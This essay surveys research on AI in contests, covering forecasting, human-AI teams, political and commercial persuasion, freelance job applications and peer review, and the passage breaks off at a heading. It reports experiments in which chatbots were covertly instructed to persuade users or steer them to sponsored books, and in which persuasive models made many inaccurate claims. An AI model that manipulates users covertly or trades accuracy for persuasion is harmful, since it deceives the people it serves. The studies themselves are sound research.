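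Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that machines and people are level at forecasting. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasters' services, and it concedes that its evidence from client work is a small sample. Its best example concerns American interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts when dramatic news came without a signal from the central bank, and they were right, whereas an AI that follows market prices moves when the market does. Good Judgment also relies on professional forecasters' large lead over AI at Metaculus, which has since disappeared.

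Market prices are harder to beat than individual people. ForecastBench includes questions on which people also bet, and *The copier line* calculates that 442 of its 527 entries did significantly worse on them than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, so copying the price would have beaten most of the field. Some specialised systems may do better with real money. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, met a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting exchange Kalshi. People at conferences hear about successes like this more often than failures, and the profits should shrink as more firms use similar systems on the same bets.

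When people and AI forecast equally well, the cheaper one gets the work. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People were too slow to compete in trading, but much forecasting has no deadline of a few microseconds, so their slowness only makes them more expensive.

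People still write the questions, build the bots and decide what to do with the answers. Alexander sees conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, as an open test for AI. Harford argues that making a forecast is valuable in itself, because it brings experts and decision-makers together to think through what might happen. That is a reason to keep people forecasting even if their numbers are no better, but it applies to the people who use the forecast, not to the contest over accuracy.

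### What a person adds to a stronger machine

The freestyle chess result of 2005 suggested that a person with a machine beats a machine alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, tested the general idea by pooling 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by 0.23. Working together helped where people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered the quality where the AI was better. Combinations fell furthest behind in tasks that involved making a decision and did better in creative tasks, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

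In a contest, the loss of 0.23 matters more than the gain of 0.64, because a rival can enter the machine without the person. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the exact averages are out of date. Most tested systems much weaker than current ones, often by having a person accept or reject a single AI recommendation. The pattern may still hold, and if it does, human help has become a handicap in more tasks as AI has overtaken people in them.

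Two later medical trials by Goh and colleagues point in that direction, though doctors aren't in a contest with each other. In the first, from 2024, 50 doctors worked through diagnostic cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76%, and those with only their usual references scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. In the second trial, published in 2025, doctors decided how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 improved their scores, but only to about the level it reached alone.

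The Metaculus series compares people with bots, so it does not measure how much a professional could add to the best bot. The professionals may also have used AI, since de Neufville says that top forecasters already use it for research. If they did and still only tied the bots, they added little of their own.

The winners of the 2005 freestyle chess event won by comparing the suggestions of several machines, and software is now taking over that task too. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional forecasters, while teams of two to ten strong bots scored around −2. The best open-source entry, nostreambot, takes the middle answer from several leading models, including one whose errors tend to differ from the others'.

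## Experiments on AI persuasion

An election campaign or a sales pitch is also a contest, but the judge is a person who can forget what they heard or refuse to listen. Researchers have run many experiments on how well AI persuades people, but most give an AI advocate to only one side.

A typical experiment measures people's opinions on an issue, randomly assigns them to a persuasive or neutral conversation, and then measures their opinions again. Participants might rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree that the government should build more nuclear power stations. Half of them then chat with an AI that argues for building the stations, and the other half chat with an AI about gardening. If the average rating rises from 50 to 60 in the first group and from 50 to 51 in the second, the effect is nine points. Some researchers question the participants again weeks or months later to see how much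 of the effect remains.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about nine points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

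Giving the models a participant's views or background added only about 0.4 points, while ten times more computing power in training added 1.6. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, level with a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The same method added less than a point to the big companies' own models. A campaign with a modest budget can therefore catch up with a richer one, which makes two-sided adoption more likely.

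The persuasive models were also less accurate. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with every persuasive feature would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate. The inaccuracy itself did not seem to make models more persuasive, because a model told to make things up did no better. But models that made more claims tended to be less accurate, so two campaigns that compete by making more claims may both become less accurate.

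In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved support by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect lasted a month. Political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. David Rand, one of the researchers, told *Scientific American* that it was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads.

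The news site Science in Poland reports that the effect in Canada was nearly three times as large as in the United States but fell by more than half when the AI could not cite facts and data. In Massachusetts, conversations about legalising psychedelics moved opinions by more than ten points. Voters have probably thought less about a ballot measure like that than about Donald Trump, which would make their opinions easier to change.

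### AI against human persuaders

Early experiments comparing AI and human persuaders gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools them and reports no consistent difference between the two. Many of these experiments used older models or single messages, and interactive set-ups tended to be more persuasive.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned a bonus for persuading others. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a partner, either Claude or a person, who argued for one of two possible answers, which was the wrong one about half the time. Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and people 59.9% of the time. Claude's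 lead was larger when it argued for the wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%) than for the right one (88.6% against 85.1%).

Random online workers are weak opponents, even with a bonus, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger ones for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited the best 87 people from a tournament of 1,154, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All three groups tried to change strangers' views on British policy by text chat.

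| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| AI | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Random online workers | 4.7 |

None of the 275 individual laypeople and debaters matched the AI's average. The coaching gave 43 debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

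The AI's advantage came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. An extra day of training cannot close that gap, because people type slowly. The experiment is weaker evidence about in-person conversations, where listeners can take in words only as fast as someone speaks them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

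Five to ten months later, among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to detect. A campaign that wants a lasting effect would have to keep talking to people, which works only if they keep listening.

### Chatbots in ordinary use

People in these experiments are paid to pay attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead examines what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers gave 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota an assistant that could search the web and answer questions. After four weeks, they told the assistant to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever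 it could do so naturally. Other users kept the normal assistant, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point (not distinguishable from zero) and the open conversation by an estimated 21.

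The assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The message also had little effect on the users it reached, about 0.07 standard deviations. A typical hidden mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words about the policy in the open conversation.

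Timing may also have widened the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among users whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours of the trial, the effect of hidden persuasion was 0.10, still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger from chatbots, though they accept that even small effects could matter in a close election.

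### When people hear both sides

Each of Lin and colleagues' participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one candidate, and Velez and colleagues' assistant argued only one side with each user. Voters in a real election hear from both campaigns. The natural test of two-sided adoption would be to have two rival campaign chatbots try to persuade the same voters, but such experiments are hard to find.

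Experiments that expose people to only one side's AI do not show what would happen if both sides used it. Suppose each of two campaigns has a chatbot that moves a voter ten points its way when the voter hears nothing else. If the voter talks to both, the effects might cancel, the campaign with the better case might gain a few points, or the voter might get tired of both and stop reading.

Suppose, as an invented rule for the contest model, that a voter's support for each side is proportional to the number of claims it makes. A campaign with AI makes 37 claims per conversation and a rival without it makes about 3, roughly what the AI and the elite debaters managed before coaching in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments. The campaign with AI gets 37/40, or 92.5%, of the voter's support. Once the rival also adopts AI, each side is back to 50%, and the voter has 74 claims to read instead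 of the 6 or so that two debaters would have made.

The closest evidence comes from AI safety research in which two AIs debate to help a person judge answers they could not check alone. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and asked them whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advocates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one.

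The two advocates partly offset each other's influence. People with mainstream views changed their answer in 24% of debates, compared with 38% of sessions with a single adviser, but the changes in debates were more often for the better. A single adviser arguing for the wrong answer especially harmed people who had started with the right one. Only about half of them kept it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with newer AI and unfamiliar scientific topics, such as the risks of "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and did not improve after a session with one adviser. On a related question that had not been debated,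 the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

An older experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), however, found no clear benefit from debate between AIs. People answered questions about a story they had not read, and they were right 78% of the time after an AI debate and 80% after hearing one AI adviser, a difference that chance could explain. When humans did the arguing, people were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. The AI systems of the time were poor at quoting useful evidence and at defending wrong answers, so an opponent had less to correct. As AI gets better at arguing for a falsehood, a rival who can answer it probably becomes more valuable.

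These debates were fairer than most political campaigns. Each question had a correct answer, both sides used the same model and had equal space, and the judge read both arguments. A campaign question such as whether to raise taxes is partly about values, so it may have no correct answer for voters to move towards. Many voters will also hear from only one side, or hear from one side much more often than the other.

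Two campaigns that both use AI may not have equally good models. The two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 came out less than eight months apart and differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares models from four companies, and Velez and colleagues cite it as evidence that Claude Sonnet models tend to persuade better than those of OpenAI, Google or xAI. A campaign therefore has a reason to upgrade whenever its rival does. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that this gives power to the companies that supply the models, because those companies decide which positions the models will argue for.

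### Warnings and trust

A campaign can also weaken its rival's AI without answering its arguments, by making people distrust it. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling them in advance that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, which remained about nine points out of 100. The effect clearly weakened only when the AI was barred from using facts and reasoned counterarguments. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found more evidence that warnings help. Participants saw a general warning before the conversation, and in one study some also learned the AI's motives.

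*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that suspecting a chatbot of partisan bias affects its persuasiveness more than knowing it is trying to persuade. ChatGPT tried to convince people of views that most economists share, and was less successful with those who had reason to think it favoured a political side. If that holds in campaigns, accusing a rival's chatbot of bias may be cheaper than building a better one. If both sides make such accusations, people may stop believing accurate chatbots too.

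People also learn to distrust bad advice. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's influence faded as the questions went on, while the human persuaders' did not. About half of Claude's suggestions were wrong, so quiz takers had good reason to become wary. Velez and colleagues found a smaller reaction to hidden persuasion. Users whose assistant had secret instructions rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. However, they used it as much as other users did during the trial and rated it as equally trustworthy.

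Audiences are a weak defence against inaccurate claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, people whose partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had lied, so someone else would have to catch the errors. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a second AI that oversees the conversation on the user's behalf, and notes that few countermeasures have been proposed. A rival campaign has a stronger motive than most to expose errors, but it has to reach the same listener to correct them.

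### Fundraising and advertising

Charities compete for donations. In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers try to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. People may guard their own savings more carefully than a small windfall.

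Shops can build persuasion into the assistant. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 regular eBook readers browsed a catalogue of real Kindle titles and chose a book to keep. Some used a chatbot instructed to steer them to sponsored titles. One version showed a "Sponsored" label and a warning, and another told the chatbot to hide what it was doing. After learning which books were sponsored, the participants chose again. The experiment measures how much a shop can gain when it controls the customer's only assistant, and the publishers of the other books had no chatbot of their own.

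Even when an advertisement works, the advertiser's profit depends on its rivals. Most online advertising space goes to the highest bidder in an automatic auction. Suppose two shops bid for the same 1,000 views, and each sale earns £20 before the cost of advertising. With ordinary advertisements, 10 of the 1,000 viewers buy, so the views are worth £200 to either shop. If one shop's AI-made advertisements double its sales, the views are worth £400 to that shop. It can win them for just over £200 and make a profit of nearly £200.

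When the other shop buys the same AI, both will bid up to £400, and the website that sells the space takes the gain. A field experiment comparing AI-made with human-made advertisements would show sales doubling whether one shop or both had the AI. It would measure the quality of the advertisement correctly but overstate what the shops earn from it. Sales may not even double for both shops. If the AI-made advertisements mostly take customers from the other shop, each shop will sell about as much as before once both use them.

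The example assumes two identical bidders. A shop with a better product or loyal customers would keep some of the gain. AI could also bring in small sellers who couldn't afford an agency. This would help those sellers but raise the price of space further.

### Attention as the limit

A campaign's total effect is roughly the share of people it reaches multiplied by how far it moves each of them. If one voter in 100 agrees to a conversation that moves their opinion by ten points, the average shift across the electorate is 0.1 points. A chatbot that is 20% more persuasive raises this to 0.12, while reaching twice as many voters raises it to 0.2. Once chatbots are good enough, campaigns gain more by finding more people willing to talk than by improving the argument.

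Few people choose to have such conversations. Velez and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, although the midterm elections were only weeks away. Requests for advice on how to vote made up 0.01%. People who do raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views are usually hard to change.

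AI makes messages cheaper to produce, but voters have no more time to read them. If both campaigns send twice as many texts, each text gets about half as much attention, or less if people start to block them. Voters' limited time would matter less if they let their own AI agents read the messages and choose for them. An agent can read everything, so rivals would again have a reason to send more. It is also unclear whether agents would judge well. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

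### Work for campaigners and salespeople

None of these experiments measured employment, so any conclusion about jobs is an inference. The most exposed work is persuading strangers by text, where AI now does better than well-paid professionals. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that campaigns could replace their text persuaders with AI rather than use it to assist them. The elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor is probably well above 1 for this kind of work, and the jobs would not come back if a rival also adopted AI.

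Getting someone to listen may still take a person. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, which favours volunteers who write to their friends and salespeople with long-standing clients. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the US and UK judge campaign outreach more harshly when it comes from an AI than from a human campaigner. However, its participants only imagined being contacted. In other research, labelling a message as AI-written has not made it less persuasive, so people may dislike a campaign's use of AI and still change their minds.

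Human contact could become more valuable as a signal. A volunteer who gives up an evening to knock on doors shows that somebody cares about the candidate, which 10,000 automatic messages do not. But this would protect a different group than the one losing work, since many people who knock on doors or write to friends are unpaid.

Chatbots can make many errors without creating much checking work for people. Suppose a chatbot makes 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation and a person needs two minutes to verify each. Checking all of them would take 44 minutes, almost five times as long as the conversation. A campaign with 100,000 conversations will not check them all this way. It is more likely to have a few people approve a list of facts beforehand and read a small sample of the chats, which takes hardly any more work as the number of voters grows. Candidates and managers still have to decide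 what to promise and which voters to pursue, but those decisions take few people however many messages the AI sends.

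## Experiments and platform data on job applications

Employers reading job applications have limited time, as voters do, but they can more easily switch to other evidence if cover letters stop helping them choose.

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how work with no direct value to an employer can still be a useful signal. Suppose a letter tailored to one job improves an applicant's prospects by an amount worth $2, and writing it takes effort worth $1 to an able applicant and $4 to a less able one. Because of this difference, only the able applicant writes the letter, so the employer can infer ability from it.

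If AI cut both applicants' costs to a tenth, tailoring would still work as a signal at a higher standard, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, because ten times as much tailoring would again cost one applicant $1 and the other $4. But if AI writes the letter for anyone at the same price, say 10 cents, both applicants send one and the employer learns nothing from it. Asking for more tailoring doesn't help, because a more tailored letter would also cost them both the same.

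### Help for half of the newcomers

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes a randomised trial of 480,948 people joining an online labour market in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT. Half of them got software that underlined errors and suggested clearer wording as they wrote their profiles, which serve as CVs on the site. The software did not write text for them or tailor it to particular jobs.

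Applicants with the software were 8% more likely to be hired, and those hired earned 8.4% more per hour, although the higher pay may reflect a different mix of people getting hired. Employers were just as satisfied with them, rating them 8.84 out of 10 on average, against 8.835 for the others. If good writing had mainly been a signal of ability, employers should have been disappointed by the applicants who had the software. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clear writing instead helps employers recognise an applicant's ability.

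Adoption in this trial was one-sided, and the trial did not measure how many jobs applicants with the software took from others. Van Inwegen and colleagues expect the number to be small because newcomers compete with many established workers. But if the number of jobs is fixed, giving everyone the software cannot raise the average applicant's chance of getting one.

### When anyone can send a tailored letter

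On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers reply with a price and a short proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs on the site from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the particular job.

Before ChatGPT, workers took a minute and a half on average to read a job post and reply. Those who took longer wrote better-tailored proposals and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers valued tailoring but did not detectably value general polish.

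The average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5 in the last months of the data. Proposals from an AI writing tool the site launched in April 2023 averaged 11.9. But tailoring became much less effective at winning jobs, and it no longer predicted a five-star rating.

| On Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer considered | about 12 | about 17 |
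| Average length of a proposal | 89 words | 111 words |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Price cut with the same effect as better tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut with the same effect as a better reputation | $28 | $46 |

"Better" in the last two rows means one standard deviation higher. For those rows and the time per application, the later period starts in March 2024. Galdin and Silbert inferred which applications employers considered from the employers' clicks and the order in which the site listed the applications.

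The proposals varied more in their scores than before, so they had not all become alike, but the differences no longer reflected how much effort applicants had made. Time spent on an application still predicted good work, but employers can't see that time. Among proposals from the site's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

The standard for applications rose, as it does in a ratchet, and then collapsed as employers gave application quality less weight. In the Tullock model, the judge always rewards higher quality, so both sides keep putting resources into it. Employers can stop rewarding it, but in a stock market, better information about a share's value is profitable however many traders have it.

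Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the launch of the site's AI tool, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs in 2023. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had it. Access to the tool made cover letters more tailored, especially for workers whose earlier letters were generic. It also seemed to raise the chance that an employer would start a conversation by about 5%, but this estimate was not robust.

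Across the site, the link between how tailored a letter was and the chance of a conversation fell by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The change began within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired on the site (51%) than among those who had not (29%).

The reward for tailoring a cover letter fell by 70% for letters from the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some workers in the second group may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers also discounted letters that workers wrote themselves, because they couldn't reliably tell the letters apart.

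*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments on hiring and start-up investing in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made screening an estimated 4% to 9% less accurate. But it made screening more accurate for applicants from countries where English is not the main language, perhaps because their English had been hiding their ability.

*Labor market signals* (2026) describes two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that influence recruiters less. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people, but this helps applicants who write their own only if recruiters can identify their letters.

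### Who gained and who lost

Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market before ChatGPT and then simulated what would happen if cover letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average pay fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they paid less for less able workers.

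Able workers lost out partly because they tended to need higher pay, which made it hard for them to compete on price. Those who needed the highest pay lost the most, and employers hired them 24% less often. A worker's reputation, country and speed of reply could not replace the cover letter as a signal of ability, because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

These figures come from a simulation in which letters lose all their value, whereas real letters kept some. Cui and colleagues saw no change in the share of jobs filled, the share completed, or average pay in the months after the AI tool arrived. This would be expected if the jobs and pay stayed the same and only the workers hired changed, although the study did not measure how able those workers were.

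### What employers turned to instead

Employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to work history after the tool's launch. The link between a worker's reputation score and the chance of a conversation with an employer became 22% stronger, and the table above shows a similar shift over a longer period. Reviews are harder to fake than a cover letter, but newcomers have none. More than four in five workers who applied for the coding jobs after ChatGPT's release had never won a job on the site.

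*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) used Upwork contracts to test how well workers' profiles and hourly rates predicted whom clients chose. In job categories that AI affects more, profiles mattered less after ChatGPT's release and rates mattered more. That may be because profiles became less trustworthy, or because clients thought AI had made workers more alike. Cui and colleagues found no significant change in employers' sensitivity to price on Freelancer.com, a rival site, so the shift to price may depend on the site or take longer to appear.

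For ordinary jobs, the economist Judd Kessler expects recommendations, networking and personal connections to become more important, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This would favour people who already know someone at the company. Kessler told Fortune (2026) that a signal that used to take effort had become "cheap talk".

Qiu and colleagues note that technology and law firms have increasingly replaced take-home tests with live, supervised ones. They add that Google is trying interviews in which programmers repair faulty code with an AI assistant, and interviewers assess how well they direct it and check its work. Such interviews can still separate candidates when everyone has AI, as long as abler candidates use it better.

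### AI on the employer's side

Interviews used to be expensive for employers because each one took up a recruiter's time. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI that interviews applicants by voice. Their field experiment covered about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

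Applicants interviewed by the AI received job offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by a person. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. In a 2026 version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of the recruiters had predicted lower-quality interviews from the AI.

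The AI interviewer covered more of the required topics and drew out more of the information that recruiters use. Given the choice, 78% of applicants preferred it, though those who did had lower test scores on average. But 5% of those assigned to the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and the system had technical problems in 7% of cases.

Recruiters in this firm accepted anyone they judged good enough, so one applicant's offer did not have to prevent another from getting one. The experiment shows that AI can collect useful information for the people judging applicants, but not what happens when applicants compete for a single place. It also covers only one firm and one type of job. After it ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm.

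The AI conducted the interviews, and people still made the final decisions. Among remote applicants who went on to start work, the median wait between interview and decision was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one, because recruiters took longer to get through interviews they had not conducted. The whole process took longer with AI interviews, at 22 days instead of 19.

Recruiters trusted the AI's interviews less than their own. A clearly better interview score raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points after a human interview and 7 after an AI one. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the language test.

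How much AI interviews save depends on local wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 where wages are low and $6.37 where they are high, compared with $1.30 to $3.03 for an AI interview. These are rough estimates, adjusted from the firm's figures and a vendor's public prices.

Other employers have applicants record their answers for software to assess. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as widely used. Employers can also use AI to write job advertisements. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Emma Wiles and John Horton in which this increased the number of advertisements but not the number of hires.

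### Less time per application, more time per job

Each application on Freelancer.com now takes less time, but there are more than twice as many applications, and the number of workers applying for these jobs rose by almost half. Multiplying the averages in the table gives about 43 minutes of applicants' time per job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes after. Both figures are rough because the time is missing for many applications, and AI may not be the only reason more people applied.

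Employers received about 2,600 words of applications per job before ChatGPT and 6,900 after. If the applications they considered were of average length, they read about 1,100 words before and 1,900 after, which is more reading but a smaller share of what arrived. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says employers get about 60 applications within a few minutes.

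Freelancer.com limits how many jobs a worker can apply for each month, from six on the free plan to 100 on the cheapest plan that includes the AI tool. Cui and colleagues think this may be why the tool's launch did not lead to a large increase in applications. LinkedIn reported 45% more applications in 2025 than a year earlier, and many people blame AI.

Most workers put little effort into the AI's drafts. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the drafts within a minute of requesting them. Workers won more jobs with the drafts they spent longer editing, but they may have spent longer on the jobs that suited them best.

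AI interviews could bring back a signal that takes effort to send, since applicants have to give up their own time. In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), the researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four real jobs to an AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. Finishing the interview may itself show that someone wants the job, but it would no longer do so if applicants could have an AI answer for them.

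An employer who interviews in person has a reason to invite only a few people. With an AI interviewer, inviting everyone costs little more, and the applicants provide most of the human time. If 60 people each spent ten minutes interviewing for one small coding job, they would spend ten hours in total, and only one would get paid work.

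## Submission and review records in science

Scientists compete for publication slots, grants and posts, and the judges are mostly other scientists. In peer review, an editor or a conference committee asks a few researchers in the field to read a paper and recommend whether to accept it. Reviewers are usually unpaid and often compete with the authors. An employer with too many cover letters can look at work histories instead, but a journal still needs someone who understands the paper, so reviewers' time limits how many submissions it can evaluate.

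Some journals no longer have enough reviewers. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, the researcher Stephen Turner (2026) quotes a journal that rejected a paper without review because its reviewing capacity "has not been able to keep pace" with submissions. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in six months and was declining more review requests than ever.

Standards were already rising before language models. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna, whose research *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* cites, found that submissions to the five leading economics journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while the number of articles those journals published fell. The acceptance rate dropped from about 15% to 6%, and the average article became almost three times as long. The economist Glenn Ellison found that publishing had slowed mainly because journals demanded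 more extensive revisions. So AI may not have caused every rise in standards since 2022.

### More papers per author

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). To measure the effect of large language models on output, the researchers left out the core AI fields, which were growing fast anyway.

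The researchers could not see who used a language model, so they inferred it from the abstracts. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written before 2023, which showed how often people and the model use each word. If the word use in a later abstract was similar enough to the model's, they counted its author as an adopter from that month on. They then compared each adopter's output before and after that month with the output of similar authors who had not adopted.

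Researchers who adopted AI posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The gains were largest for people who probably write English as a second language. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted between 43.0% and 89.3% more, depending on the archive, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% more for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

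The method misses anyone who edited the model's text heavily, or who used AI for code or analysis but wrote the abstract without it. It also cannot tell which co-author used the model. If some supposed non-adopters were using AI, the true effect is larger than the estimate. Other errors make the estimate too high. A researcher in a productive spell posts more papers, and each gives the detector another chance to flag one, so the "adoption" date may mark only the start of a busy period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect, although the link stayed positive when they changed the detection method and the threshold.

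The estimate also measures a one-sided advantage, because it compares adopters with non-adopters. Posting a preprint does not displace another, so the contest begins only when these papers reach journals and conferences.

Polished writing had been a rough sign of careful work in science. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference showed the same reversal. In job applications, polished writing only became a weaker signal, but in science it became a negative one, perhaps because authors with little to say left more of the writing to the model. However, publication is an imperfect measure of quality, and some reviewers may have marked papers down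 because they sounded like AI.

### Submission counts

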